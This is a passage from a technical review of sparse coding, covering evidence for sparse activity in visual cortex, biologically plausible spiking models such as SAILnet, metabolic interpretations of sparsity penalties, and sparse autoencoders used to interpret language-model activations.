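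The model reproduced end-stopping, in which a neuron responds less to a bar once the bar extends beyond its receptive field. Zhu and Rozell separated the feedforward and inhibitory inputs to one end-stopped unit. As the bar lengthened, the feedforward input levelled off, but inhibition kept rising. Most of the inhibition came from units whose receptive fields overlapped that unit's and lay along the same line, as expected from explaining away.

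The model also reproduced surround suppression, in which enlarging a grating beyond the receptive field weakens the response. Many units showed little suppression and a few showed a lot, as in recordings from cats. Gratings in the surround suppressed a unit most when they matched its preferred orientation, probably because units with similar preferences overlap most and so compete most strongly. The model also showed cross-orientation suppression, in which adding a second grating at right angles to the preferred one weakens the response to the first.

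The width of the model's orientation tuning stayed nearly constant as contrast changed. A filter with a fixed threshold would respond to a wider range of orientations at high contrast, because its responses to more orientations would exceed the threshold.

The sizes of the effects agree less well:

| Average measure | Recorded neurons | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in surround suppression between low and high contrast | 0.06 | 0.02 |
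| Best stimulus size at low contrast, relative to high contrast | 2.3 | 1.16 |
| Response with the most favourable surround, relative to none (high contrast) | 1.44 | 1.15 |
| The same at low contrast | 1.71 | 1.31 |
| Response after adding a crossed grating, relative to before (high contrast) | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| The same at low contrast | 0.11 | 0.59 |

The third to sixth rows show that the surround boosts real neurons more than model units, and that crossed gratings also suppress real neurons more. At low contrast, the second grating removed 89% of the response in cats but only 41% in the model, although Zhu and Rozell describe the discrepancy for crossed gratings as small. One likely reason is that real neurons' responses level off (saturate) as contrast rises, and the model has no such mechanism. For the expansion of receptive fields at low contrast, Zhu and Rozell also point to differences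 in how researchers measure it and choose neurons. For example, a later study found that the best bar length did not depend on contrast in up to 40% of cat V1 neurons.

A more serious problem is that the model matches the recordings best when the energy is not fully minimised. The simulation allowed 25 small steps per stimulus, representing about one thirtieth of a second, so the code was still changing when the next stimulus arrived. When Zhu and Rozell let the circuit settle, surround suppression silenced an unrealistically large share of the units. The results therefore support the energy function combined with a circuit of a particular speed. Zhu and Rozell could also reproduce conflicting results from different laboratories by changing λ or the settling time. They suggest that these changes might reflect differences in species or anaesthesia, but this flexibility makes the model harder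 to refute.

Other models produce many of the same effects. A model based on predictive coding, in which neurons signal what other neurons have failed to predict, had already reproduced most of them. Divisive normalisation, which divides each neuron's response by the pooled activity of others, accounts for several. The argument for sparse coding is that a single objective produces the receptive fields, the interactions and much of the variation between cells. The model also predicts that neurons with smaller receptive fields should show stronger surround suppression. Zhu and Rozell knew of no direct test of this prediction, although two earlier sets of recordings suggest it is correct.

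### Measuring sparseness in V1

The best-known evidence that V1 activity is sparse comes from Vinje and Gallant (2000), in *Sparse Coding and Decorrelation in Primary Visual Cortex During Natural Vision*. They recorded from 61 neurons in two awake macaques during films that imitated what a neuron receives as the eyes jump around a photograph. The films were between one and four times as wide as the neuron's receptive field. To measure lifetime sparseness, they used

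S = [1 − (mean of r)² / (mean of r²)] / (1 − 1/n),

where r is the response to each of n film frames. S is 0% if the neuron responds equally to every frame and 100% if it responds to only one.

Average sparseness rose from 41% for films confined to the receptive field to 52%, 61% and 62% for films two, three and four times as wide. If a neuron responded equally to a fraction p of many frames and not at all to the rest, its sparseness would be about 1 − p. For such a neuron, the rise from 41% to 62% would mean responding to 38% of frames instead of 59%. That is a substantial change, but 38% is still more activity than the word "sparse" suggests.

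Part of this sparseness comes from timing, because neurons often fire a burst when the gaze lands somewhere new and then fire less. When Vinje and Gallant averaged the responses within each fixation, sparseness fell to 23% for the narrowest films and 45% for the widest, but it still increased with width.

Wider films also made neurons' responses less alike. If each neuron's responses to the successive frames are treated as a vector, the angle between two neurons' vectors measures how much their response patterns differ. The angle is 0° if the patterns are proportional and 90° if the neurons never respond to the same frame. Among pairs of neurons shown nearly the same film, it averaged 51° with narrow films and 67° with the widest. The kurtosis of all responses pooled together rose from 4.1 to 10.2.

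Competition between units predicts these trends, because a wider image lets other neurons explain away more of the content of a receptive field. But divisive normalisation could produce them too. In the 22 neurons tested, random sequences of gratings gave about the same sparseness as natural films, so the neurons may respond sparsely to many oriented patterns, not specifically to natural scenes. Vinje and Gallant also estimated population sparseness from neurons recorded in separate sessions, so they did not observe how many neurons were active at the same moment.

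### Ferrets become less sparse as they mature

In 2009, Pietro Berkes, Ben White and József Fiser reported that V1 activity in awake young ferrets watching natural films became less sparse with age. If V1 learns a sparse code, one might expect the opposite, because the coefficients in Olshausen and Field's experiment became sparser during training. Other researchers had shown that ferret neurons become more selective for orientation and direction during the same period, so sparseness fell while receptive fields were being refined.

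Zylberberg and DeWeese replied that a model can learn a sparse code while its activity becomes less sparse. They used SAILnet, a network of spiking neurons that adjust their thresholds to maintain a target firing rate. When the network started with high thresholds and strong inhibition, very few neurons responded. Learning then reduced sparseness by all three of their measures, while the initially random receptive fields became localised and oriented. When the network started with low thresholds and weak inhibition, sparseness rose instead. Both versions ended with similar receptive fields and sparseness.

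They got the same result from Olshausen and Field's original program by changing only the length of the random starting functions. If the functions start very short, each needs a large coefficient to contribute to the reconstruction. The penalty discourages large coefficients, so units that would add little stay almost inactive. As the functions lengthen during training, more units become active and sparseness falls. If the functions start long, sparseness rises during training instead.

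This reply removes the contradiction, but it also makes a change in sparseness during development poor evidence for or against a sparse coding objective, because the trend depends on the starting state. The simulations also do not show that young ferrets begin in the required state, with activity sparser than in adults because of high thresholds or strong inhibition. The comparison is also rough, because the ferret electrodes picked up groups of neighbouring neurons, which tend to have similar receptive fields, whereas Zylberberg and DeWeese added up the activity of eight model neurons chosen at random.

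Other results from ferrets are harder to reconcile with efficient coding. As the animals matured, correlations between V1 neurons increased, and activity without a stimulus came to resemble activity during natural films. Berkes and colleagues later proposed that V1 learns what scenes are likely and uses this knowledge to interpret new input. Zylberberg and DeWeese concede that the rise in correlations conflicts with the usual argument from redundancy reduction, but they note that the proposal from Berkes and colleagues has not yet explained the shapes of simple-cell receptive fields.

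### Evidence for distributed responses

Recent recordings from adult animals suggest that many V1 neurons are not sparse at all. In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026) analysed 453 V1 neurons from two macaques that viewed thousands of natural images. They trained a "digital twin", a neural network that predicts each neuron's responses, and used it to estimate how 443 well-predicted neurons would respond to 1.2 million images, more than an animal could view.

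They measured lifetime sparseness by skewness, which is high when a few images produce strong responses and most produce weak ones. An exponential distribution, often taken as a sign of an efficient sparse code, has a skewness of 2. Of the 443 neurons, 315 had a lower skewness. The cut-off is only a convenience, because the neurons ranged continuously from very sparse to broadly responsive.

The less sparse neurons tended to fire steadily even when the monkey looked at a grey screen, so images could push their activity down as well as up. Karantzas and colleagues found that the images that most suppressed a neuron had features in common, just as its preferred images did, and they call this dual-feature selectivity. The suppressing images could differ from the preferred images in several ways at once, including orientation, spatial frequency and texture. The same general pattern appeared in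 V4, a later visual area, and in mice.

Most of this evidence comes from the digital twins, and the suppressing images they selected from the large collection still need testing in animals. The recordings provide some direct support, because among 75 images that the monkeys had viewed repeatedly, the one the twin ranked lowest for a non-sparse V1 neuron usually brought that neuron's recorded firing below baseline. However, skewness estimated by the twins correlated at only 0.54 with skewness measured from the V1 recordings, so the exact proportion of non-sparse neurons is uncertain.

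The energy function is compatible with some of these findings. Its coefficients can be negative, and a neuron with a raised baseline could represent a negative coefficient by firing less. But the image that suppressed it most would be its preferred pattern with light and dark reversed. Karantzas and colleagues found this kind of suppression in simulated idealised simple cells, but it does not account for the other differences they saw in real neurons. Competition from overlapping basis functions might explain more of these differences, and a sparse coding simulation with raised baselines could test that.

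Karantzas and colleagues point out that broadly responsive neurons could still form a sparse population code if different neurons respond to different images. But if each neuron is either active or inactive, the average share of neurons active per image must equal the average share of images that activate a neuron, so a population in which most neurons respond to many images cannot have only a few active at a time.

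Karantzas and colleagues suggest that a neuron gains capacity by using its whole range of firing rates. The information that a response r carries about an image x is

H(r) − H(r | x).

The first term measures how varied the neuron's responses are overall, and the second measures noise, which is how much they vary when the image stays the same. Varied but reliable responses raise the first term without raising the second. This proposal, presented as a hypothesis, reverses Barlow's preference for low entropy in individual neurons. It also requires more energy because the neurons fire more.

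Sampling bias may make V1 look less sparse than it is, because electrodes detect large, active neurons more easily than quiet ones. Olshausen and Field raised this problem in *How Close Are We to Understanding V1?* (2005). They estimated that physiologists had characterised about 40% of V1's neurons, and that standard models explained 30% to 40% of the variation in those neurons' responses under natural conditions. Multiplying the two gives 12% to 16%, which left roughly 85% of V1's function unexplained.

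That estimate was rough, and prediction has improved since. The digital twins' predictions had a correlation above 0.4 with the average recorded response for 98% of the V1 neurons. But their features came from a network trained to classify images and then tuned to the recordings, not from sparse coding.

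## Could neurons carry out this minimisation?

A network of neurons could plausibly carry out inference, as the locally competitive algorithm suggests. Learning the dictionary is harder. Let φᵢₖ be the weight that unit i gives to pixel k. For that one connection, the 1996 learning rule is

Δφᵢₖ = η⟨aᵢ(xₖ − Σₘ aₘφₘₖ)⟩.

The sum over m is the whole network's reconstruction of the pixel, so it depends on the activity and weights of every unit. A synapse, the junction between two neurons, probably has access only to the activity of the neurons on either side and its own current strength. Neuroscientists call a learning rule local if it uses only this information. The locally competitive algorithm has a similar problem, because the inhibition between two units must equal the overlap of their basis functions and so would have to change whenever either receptive field changed.

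The difficulty disappears with a single unit, since there are no other units in the sum. *Nonlinear Hebbian learning as a unifying principle in receptive field formation* (2016) shows that one-unit sparse coding amounts to a Hebbian rule with a nonlinearity and normalised weights. But if many such units each learned alone, they could all learn the same pattern.

The other obstacle is that units in the original model exchange continuous values, positive or negative, throughout inference, while cortical neurons send spikes, which are brief and nearly identical electrical impulses. Pairing units of opposite sign, as Zhu and Rozell did, solves the problem of negative values, but it is still doubtful that a continuous value represents a spike count well if most neurons fire once or not at all.

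### SAILnet

Zylberberg, Murphy and DeWeese (2011), in *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons*, addressed both obstacles with SAILnet, the network behind the ferret simulations. It is a variation on an earlier network by Peter Földiák, and processes each image patch as follows:

1. Every unit starts at rest. It adds up its weighted pixel inputs, subtracts inhibition whenever another unit spikes, and gradually leaks what it has accumulated.
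2. When a unit's internal state exceeds its threshold θᵢ, it fires a spike and returns to rest.
3. After five time constants, each unit's output is its spike count, nᵢ.
4. The counts then change the feedforward weights φ, the inhibitory weights W and the thresholds θ:

Δφᵢₖ ∝ nᵢ(xₖ − nᵢφᵢₖ)

ΔWᵢₘ ∝ nᵢnₘ − p²

Δθᵢ ∝ nᵢ − p.

The feedforward rule is Hebbian, with a subtracted term that keeps the weights from growing without limit. The constant p is the target for each unit's average spike count. If two units fired independently at this average, the mean product of their spike counts would be p², so inhibition between them grows when the mean product is above p² and shrinks when it is below. A unit's threshold rises when it fires more than its target. Every quantity in these rules is available at the synapse or inside the unit.

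To see why the feedforward rule can replace the original, put spike counts into the original rule and multiply it out. If the weights change slowly, the average change is proportional to

⟨nᵢxₖ⟩ − ⟨nᵢ²⟩φᵢₖ − Σₘ≠ᵢ ⟨nᵢnₘ⟩φₘₖ.

SAILnet drops the sum over the other units, which holds all the non-local information. If the units are uncorrelated, ⟨nᵢnₘ⟩ equals p², where p is the mean spike count per unit. The network used about 75 spikes per patch across 1,536 units, so p was about 0.05 and p² about 0.0025. By contrast, ⟨nᵢ²⟩ is at least 0.05, because spike counts are whole numbers. Each of the other units therefore contributes little, but there are 1,535 of them, so the approximation works only if their positive and negative weights at a given pixel also largely cancel. Zylberberg and colleagues expect this because the signs are close to random.

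SAILnet approximately minimises only the error term of E, under the constraints that neurons fire at a fixed average rate p and that their activity is uncorrelated. The rate p therefore controls sparseness, as λ does in E. The inhibitory weights and thresholds act as Lagrange multipliers, the terms that enforce constraints in an optimisation.

Zylberberg and colleagues trained the network on 16 × 16 patches from Olshausen and Field's whitened photographs. The network had 1,536 units for 256 pixels, making it six times overcomplete. They compare this to three times in Rehn and Sommer's model because that model's units could take either sign. They then fitted Gabor functions to the learned fields and to 250 macaque fields from Ringach's laboratory. After they excluded poor fits and fields too close to the edge of the patch, 299 model fields and 116 macaque fields remained. On a plot of width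 against length, the model's fields covered the region that the macaque fields occupied, including blobs, Gabor-like patterns and elongated edge detectors.

This is good evidence that local rules can produce the full range of shapes, but weaker evidence about their proportions, because so many fields dropped out and Zylberberg and colleagues accepted looser fits for the noisier macaque data. The comparison also leaves out shapes that are not Gabor-like, such as centre-surround fields.

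The trained network had strong inhibition between units with overlapping fields, so it learned roughly the pattern of inhibition that the locally competitive algorithm assumes. The inhibitory connection strengths were approximately lognormal, with many weak connections and a few very strong ones. Physiologists had found this kind of distribution for excitatory connections in rat V1 but had not measured it for inhibitory ones.

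SAILnet still breaks several biological constraints. Its inputs are continuous pixel values, whereas V1 receives spikes, and it alternates between inference and learning. Its units also inhibit one another directly and send the network's output to later areas. This conflicts with Dale's law, which here means that a neuron either excites all its targets or inhibits all of them.

### Separate excitatory and inhibitory cells

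King, Zylberberg and DeWeese (2012) gave SAILnet a separate inhibitory population in *Inhibitory interneurons enable sparse code formation in a spiking circuit model*. Excitatory cells drive the inhibitory cells, which learn to detect and suppress correlations among the excitatory cells. The network learned Gabor-like fields from 8 × 8 patches. In large enough networks, reconstruction error stopped falling once inhibitory cells made up about 20% of the total, which is close to their share in visual cortex. This version respects Dale's law for connections within V1, but its input is still patches of pixels rather than spikes from earlier cells.

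Learning can also be made local by letting some cells carry the residual. In *Toward a Biologically Plausible Model of LGN-V1 Pathways Based on Efficient Coding*, Lian, Grayden and colleagues (2019) used the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), the relay between the eyes and V1, for this. Feedback from V1 subtracts the reconstruction from the LGN's input, so a synapse between the two areas has the residual on one side and the coefficient on the other. The original learning rule requires only these two quantities. Olshausen and Field had suggested such a loop in 1997, but its feedback weights had to be exactly equal and opposite to the feedforward ones. It was unclear how neurons would keep them matched. In the 2019 model, the connections in both directions learn by local rules.

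Lian and colleagues also split the LGN into ON cells, which respond to light spots, and OFF cells, which respond to dark ones. The trained model reproduced the push-pull effect, in which a light spot excites a simple cell and a dark spot at the same place inhibits it. However, the model's cells have continuous firing rates instead of spikes. The same cell can make both excitatory and inhibitory connections, and some of the direct connections between the LGN and V1 are inhibitory, although the real long-range connections are excitatory. Lian and colleagues suggest that intermediate inhibitory cells could provide the inhibition.

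Ruslim, Spencer and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of sparse coding, balance and decorrelation*, started from biology and did not write down an energy function. Their network has 400 excitatory and 100 inhibitory cells, which receive spikes from 512 simulated ON and OFF cells. Every synapse changes according to the relative timing of spikes in the two cells it connects. After training on natural images, 369 of the 400 excitatory cells had receptive fields that a Gabor function fitted with less than 10% error. The shapes of these fields fell within the range seen in cat and macaque cells but did not cover all of it.

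The resulting sparseness is emergent, as Ruslim and colleagues describe it, in the sense that no penalty imposes it. However, adjustable thresholds hold the excitatory cells to an average of 2 spikes per second, much as p does in SAILnet. Raising this target rate made the activity less sparse and the receptive fields more alike. The model also connects every V1 cell to every other, so it can't form the orderly maps of preferred orientation found in cats and primates. Its synapses are simplified to inject fixed amounts of current, and its excitatory cells excite one another only weakly.

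A separate line of work derives spiking networks from an objective instead of training them. According to *Modeling Inhibitory Interneurons in Efficient Sensory Coding Models*, one such network, by Boerlin and colleagues, contains the same matrix of overlaps, ΦᵀΦ, that governs competition in sparse coding. Koren, Blanco Malerba and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient coding in biophysically realistic excitatory-inhibitory spiking networks*, developed this approach. Their excitatory population minimises

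‖x − x̂‖² + β Σᵢ rᵢ²,

where x is now a set of slowly varying signals, x̂ is the population's estimate of them, rᵢ is a running measure of neuron i's firing rate and β is a positive constant. The inhibitory population has a similar objective, but tracks the excitatory estimate instead of the stimulus. Apart from some added noise, a neuron fires only if a spike would immediately lower its population's objective. This condition leads to standard equations for a spiking neuron, with connections whose strength is proportional to how similarly two neurons respond to the stimulus.

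Stimulating one excitatory neuron in the simulation reduced the firing of similarly tuned excitatory neurons, as experimenters had observed in visual cortex. This is explaining away, carried out through inhibitory cells. The best ratio of excitatory to inhibitory neurons was 3.75 to 1, also close to the biological value, although it depends on the choice to weight error at 70% and firing cost at 30%. A version with a single cell type was slightly more efficient, but separate populations kept firing rates in a realistic range when β was too low.

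The network's weights come from the derivation, so it leaves the problem of local learning unsolved. Koren and colleagues tested it on three abstract stimulus features and drew each neuron's tuning at random, so it also doesn't explain why receptive fields look like edges. It has no connections between excitatory neurons, which is probably why it didn't reproduce another experimental result, that neurons with very similar tuning can excite each other.

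### Is the energy a metabolic cost?

Koren and colleagues call their sum of squared rates a metabolic cost. In the sparse coding "energy", only the sparseness penalty could represent the metabolic energy used by neural activity. The other term is reconstruction error, which consumes no metabolic energy.

Spikes use a substantial amount of energy. *Binary Sparse Codes* (Ramos, SaCouto and Wichert, 2026) summarises several estimates. Laughlin and colleagues estimated that sending one bit with spikes uses 1 million to 10 million molecules of ATP, which cells use as fuel. Attwell and Laughlin concluded that the brain's energy supply allows at most about 15% of neurons to be active at once, while Lennie's estimate was well under 1%. These two limits are far apart, but both favour a code with few spikes.

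Whether a penalty measures that cost depends on its formula. Suppose that ten spikes come either from one neuron or from ten:

| Measure | One neuron fires ten spikes | Ten neurons fire one spike each |
|---|---|---|
| Number of spikes | 10 | 10 |
| L1 | 10 | 10 |
| L0 | 1 | 10 |
| log(1 + x²) | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| x² | 100 | 10 |

If every spike uses the same amount of energy, only the L1 penalty is proportional to the total energy used. L0 and the logarithmic penalty are larger when the same number of spikes is spread over more neurons. The squared penalty, which Koren and colleagues use, becomes ten times smaller when the spikes are spread evenly over ten times as many neurons, so a network can reduce it without becoming sparse.

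Even L1 measures spikes only if the coefficients are firing rates. A neuron that normally fires ten spikes could represent a coefficient of −5 by firing five, and L1 would then penalise a response that uses less energy than normal. The lengths of the basis functions also have to stay fixed. Otherwise the model could reduce activity by strengthening the weights, and stronger weights would use energy in a brain too.

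The penalty also omits some of the spikes fired in finding the code. It applies to the final coefficients, but units that end up silent may fire during the competition, like the second unit in the earlier two-function example. And it leaves out the inhibitory cells, which would fire a third of all the spikes in V1 at the target rates that Ruslim and colleagues set.

A good fit between the L1 penalty and the number of spikes does not mean that the penalty's purpose is to save energy. In the probabilistic interpretation, λ depends only on the noise and the typical size of the coefficients, so the same formula would apply even if spikes used no energy.

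### Equal activity, unequal information

A low spike count is easy to achieve if the code doesn't have to be informative. Ramos and colleagues compared methods whose codes all had exactly 16 active bits out of 1,024, so every code had the same L0 and, if each active bit stands for one spike, used the same metabolic energy. They encoded 1,000 images of handwritten digits and measured how well each method gave similar images similar codes and how evenly it used the 1,024 bits across the images.

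Random codes used the bits almost perfectly evenly but preserved no similarity. An autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct its input, generally separated the digits best, but its best settings used the bits unevenly. Only Competitive Sparse Codes, a method with local Hebbian learning, used the bits nearly evenly while preserving a moderate amount of similarity. Ramos and colleagues treat even use as a measure of sparsity, but here it does not affect the number of spikes.

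Sparse coding preserved similarity worst of the trained methods. But this is a poor test, because Ramos and colleagues had to convert its continuous coefficients to bits by keeping only the 16 largest, and they suspect that this step discarded much of what the method had learned.

### A cost that comes from the objective

Vafaii and Yates (2026), in *Metabolic cost of information processing in Poisson variational autoencoders*, argue that a model's objective can penalise firing without an explicitly added penalty term. In a variational autoencoder, an encoder turns each input into a probability distribution over codes, and a decoder reconstructs the input from a code drawn from that distribution. The objective adds the expected reconstruction error to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much information the input adds to the model's prior expectations about the code.

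Most such models use Gaussian distributions. In the Poisson version, each code is a list of random spike counts. A unit has a baseline rate r₀, which the encoder multiplies by a gain g for each image, and its KL term is

r₀(g log g − g + 1).

For a baseline of one spike, this term is 0 when the unit stays at baseline, 0.39 when its rate doubles and 1 when it falls silent. So for any one image, silence can be penalised more than increased firing. Vafaii and Yates base their metabolic interpretation on the factor r₀, which makes the term smaller for units with low baselines.

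The reconstruction error keeps the model from reducing all its rates to zero. The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, and with a linear decoder this noise adds Σᵢ rᵢ‖φᵢ‖² to the expected squared error, where rᵢ is the unit's rate for the image. If every rate doubles and every basis function halves, the average reconstruction stays the same and the noise term halves, but the KL term doubles. The model can therefore reconstruct more accurately by using more spikes, and the weight β on the KL term sets the balance between the two. This trade-off also keeps the model from shrinking its rates and lengthening its basis functions to compensate, a problem that Olshausen and Field had to prevent by controlling the lengths of their basis functions.

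Vafaii and Yates tested this on whitened 16 × 16 patches of natural images, with 64 to 2,048 units and values of β from 0.01 to 8. As β increased, average activity in the Poisson models fell by nearly two orders of magnitude, and the share of silent units rose steadily. In Gaussian models that set negative values to zero, activity barely changed, and about half the units were silent at every β of 1 or more. The Gaussian KL term depends on changes relative to the prior's spread, so it does not favour low activity.

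The result ties a penalty on firing to the statistics of spike counts, which is a firmer basis than choosing L1 for convenience. The Poisson distribution is still an assumption, and many cortical neurons are more variable than it allows. Vafaii and Yates point out that the negative binomial, which suits such neurons, also has a KL term proportional to the baseline rate. But neither term fully accounts for the energy that neurons use. In the Poisson model, a unit that fired at its baseline rate for every image and had a basis function of zero would add nothing to the objective, although in a brain its spikes would use as much ATP as any others.

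## How does the same objective reappear in sparse autoencoders?

The energy function is not specific to images or brains, so researchers can minimise it for any large collection of vectors. Since 2021, several groups have applied versions of it to vectors from inside language models, aiming to find a practical way to break a model's internal state into parts that a person could understand.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each layer computes a list of numbers called an activation vector. In some layers, each number is the output of one artificial neuron, so the obvious way to study the model is to look at which text activates each neuron.

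### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

This approach often fails. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

One proposed explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as whether the text is in French. Each feature has its own direction in the space of activation vectors. A 512-dimensional space has at most 512 mutually perpendicular directions, so if there are more features than that, some of their directions can't be perpendicular to each other. Reading off one of those features then also picks up some of the others.

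Sparsity makes this interference tolerable. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses the smallest case, in which two features share a single dimension. Suppose neither feature is ever negative and the network stores their difference, h = f₁ − f₂. When only one feature is present, the sign of h shows which one it is and the size of h gives its value. The network can recover both features by setting negative values to zero, once for h and once for −h. This fails only when both features are present, so it becomes almost perfect as the features become rarer. By contrast, a linear readout recovers at most half of each feature's variance.

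If the hypothesis is right, an activation vector is a sparse sum of overlapping directions, as in the linear image model with an overcomplete dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) describe finding those directions as equivalent to the problem Olshausen and Field posed in 1997. Principal component analysis and standard independent component analysis can't solve it because they return no more directions than the activation vector has dimensions.

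Polysemantic neurons are only weak evidence for superposition. A network could store its features along perpendicular directions that don't line up with its neurons, and each neuron would then respond to several features without any superposition.

Bricken and colleagues found another cause of polysemantic neurons when they trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This rules out superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic. Suppose that a model has a single on-off neuron and that the text contains one of four equally likely features, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model can predict that feature's token with certainty, but for the other three features it must split its probability evenly among three tokens. Its average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for two of the features,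 the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favours the polysemantic neuron. Bricken and colleagues gave up on building models with interpretable neurons and turned to decomposing the activations of ordinary models.

### The sparse autoencoder and its loss

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small, separate network that learns to reconstruct activation vectors collected from a language model. The language model itself does not change. The parts of an SAE correspond closely to those of sparse coding:

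| Sparse coding of images | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|
| Image patch, x | Activation vector, x |
| Basis function, φᵢ | Column of the decoder's weights |
| Coefficient, aᵢ | Activation of one latent |
| Energy, E | Training loss |
| Search for the best code | One pass through a trained encoder |

The encoder computes the code, and the decoder uses it to reconstruct the input:

a = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

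x̂ = Φa + b.

ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, replaces negative values with zero. The matrix W holds the encoder's weights, and b and c are learned offsets. The standard training loss, averaged over many activation vectors, is

½‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ aᵢ.

Since the latents are never negative, their sum is the L1 penalty. SAE papers usually leave out the ½.

Gradient descent adjusts the encoder and decoder together in a single loop, replacing the inner and outer loops of Olshausen and Field's 1996 method. The update to each decoder column is still the residual multiplied by the latent's activation, as in their learning rule.

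As in earlier sparse coding, an SAE can lower its penalty by shrinking its latents and lengthening its decoder columns. Cunningham and colleagues prevent this by fixing each column's length at 1. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, let the lengths vary but multiply each latent's penalty by the length of its column, so halving a latent and doubling its column leaves the penalty unchanged.

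### What changes when the input is a language model

The trained encoder is the largest departure from sparse coding. It computes the code with a single matrix multiplication followed by a ReLU, so latents cannot compete and the code generally does not have the lowest energy. Bricken and colleagues tried several classical dictionary learning methods before choosing the SAE. They chose it partly for scale, because they had 8 billion activation vectors to train on. They also worried that iterative methods might be powerful enough to recover features that the language model itself could not access, since the model's own layers use operations much like those of an SAE encoder. This second reason is plausible, but Shi and colleagues note that its proponents have not tested it.

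An SAE also has no negative coefficients, so, like Zhu and Rozell's model, it needs two units to represent opposite directions. This restriction seems natural for many features of text. A mention of Paris, for example, can be present or absent, but a negative amount of it would make little sense.

Sparse autoencoders use far larger dictionaries. Olshausen and Field trained 192 basis functions on patches of 256 pixels, while Bricken and colleagues trained up to 131,072 latents on the activations of 512 neurons, or 256 latents per neuron.

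The hardest difference to deal with is that there is no independent map of the features in a language model, whereas Olshausen and Field could compare their basis functions with receptive fields that physiologists had already measured. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single measure of success and found none that was satisfactory. One candidate was the total information in the autoencoder and the data, which is close to the description length that the energy approximates. It did not generally track how interpretable the latents seemed, and some codes with hundreds of active latents scored better than much sparser ones. They instead combined manual inspection, how often the latents fired, reconstruction error, and tests on toy models with known features.

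We also can't infer how many features a model has from the size of a dictionary. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope is a public collection of more than 400 SAEs for the Gemma 2 language models. According to Shi and colleagues, DeepMind said in the release that many latents probably overlap, and that 30 million latents would not prove that there are 30 million features.

### From word embeddings to GPT-4

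Researchers first applied dictionary learning to word embeddings, which represent each word by the same vector in every context. *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (Yun, Chen and colleagues, 2021) cites work by Faruqui and colleagues (2015), Arora and colleagues (2018), and Zhang and colleagues, including Olshausen (2019). In one example, the vector for "apple" decomposes into 0.09 of a dessert component, 0.11 of "organism", 0.16 of "fruit", 0.22 of "mobile & IT" and 0.42 of everything else. The sparse code separated the fruit from the company, which the embedding had combined in a single vector.

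Yun and colleagues then moved from fixed embeddings to activations, which depend on the surrounding text. Olshausen was again a co-author, as was Yann LeCun, who had helped develop learned ISTA. They studied BERT, a 12-layer language model with 768 numbers per token at each layer, and trained one dictionary for all the layers. They used sparse coding rather than an autoencoder, minimising E with an L1 penalty and non-negative coefficients. Each code took up to 1,000 iterations of FISTA, and training took about two days on one graphics card.

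At the lowest layer, one basis function responded to every sense of the word "left", but by layer 4 its strongest responses were all to the verb, as in "he left the building". A classifier that used only this function's coefficient separated the verb from other uses with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 96.5%, compared with 96.3% for a version of BERT trained specifically to label parts of speech. Other basis functions responded to longer patterns. For example, one responded to a measurement followed by its conversion in brackets. None of its 200 strongest responses at layer 4 or 6 fitted this pattern, compared with 95.5% at layer 10. These examples were selected, so they don't show how many of the basis functions have such clear meanings.

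Two groups published work on SAEs in the autumn of 2023. Cunningham and colleagues studied two small models from the Pythia family, mainly the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. To score a latent, they had a language model describe the text that activated it and use this description to predict its activation on other text, then measured the correlation between predicted and actual activations. On average, latents scored well above individual entries of the activation vector, random directions and principal components. The advantage shrank in later layers. Independent component analysis scored about as well by layer 4, and the final layer showed little improvement. Even in an early layer, the first five latents in one dictionary had scores ranging from −0.11 to 0.57, so many descriptions were poor.

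They also tested what the sparsity penalty contributes. They edited the model's activations so that it would complete a sentence with a different name, and counted how many components they had to change. Sparse dictionaries needed fewer changes than principal components did, but a dictionary trained without the penalty (λ = 0) did not have this advantage. This is fairly direct evidence that the penalty matters, although it covers only one task.

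Bricken and colleagues studied a language model with a single layer and examined a dictionary of 4,096 latents in detail. One latent responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activated the latent, and 98% of those that activated it most strongly. Only one neuron had any Arabic text among its 20 strongest examples, and only one of those 20 was Arabic. A second language model, trained from a different random start, yielded a latent whose activations correlated at 0.91 with the first one's. They chose the Arabic latent because the script has its own characters, which makes the latent easy to check.

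In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, training dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on its middle layer. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance. Some latents, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge, responded to the same concept in several languages and in images, even though the SAEs were trained only on text. Others responded to security flaws in code or to deception, but Templeton and colleagues caution that a model can represent lying without being inclined to lie.

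At OpenAI, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained 16 million latents on GPT-4. They also measured how reconstruction improves with size. For n latents, of which k are active at once, they fitted the error, as a share of the variance, with

exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k).

With 32 active latents, doubling the dictionary lowers the first term by about 11%. The second term is about 0.20 regardless of n, so the formula implies that about a fifth of the variance would remain unexplained however large the dictionary became. Gao and colleagues suggest that the activations may contain unstructured noise or other kinds of structure. The formula can't hold without limit, because an infinite dictionary could have a separate latent for every possible activation vector. As they point out, such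 a dictionary would reconstruct perfectly but be useless, like an image dictionary that contained every training patch.

### Latents that never activate

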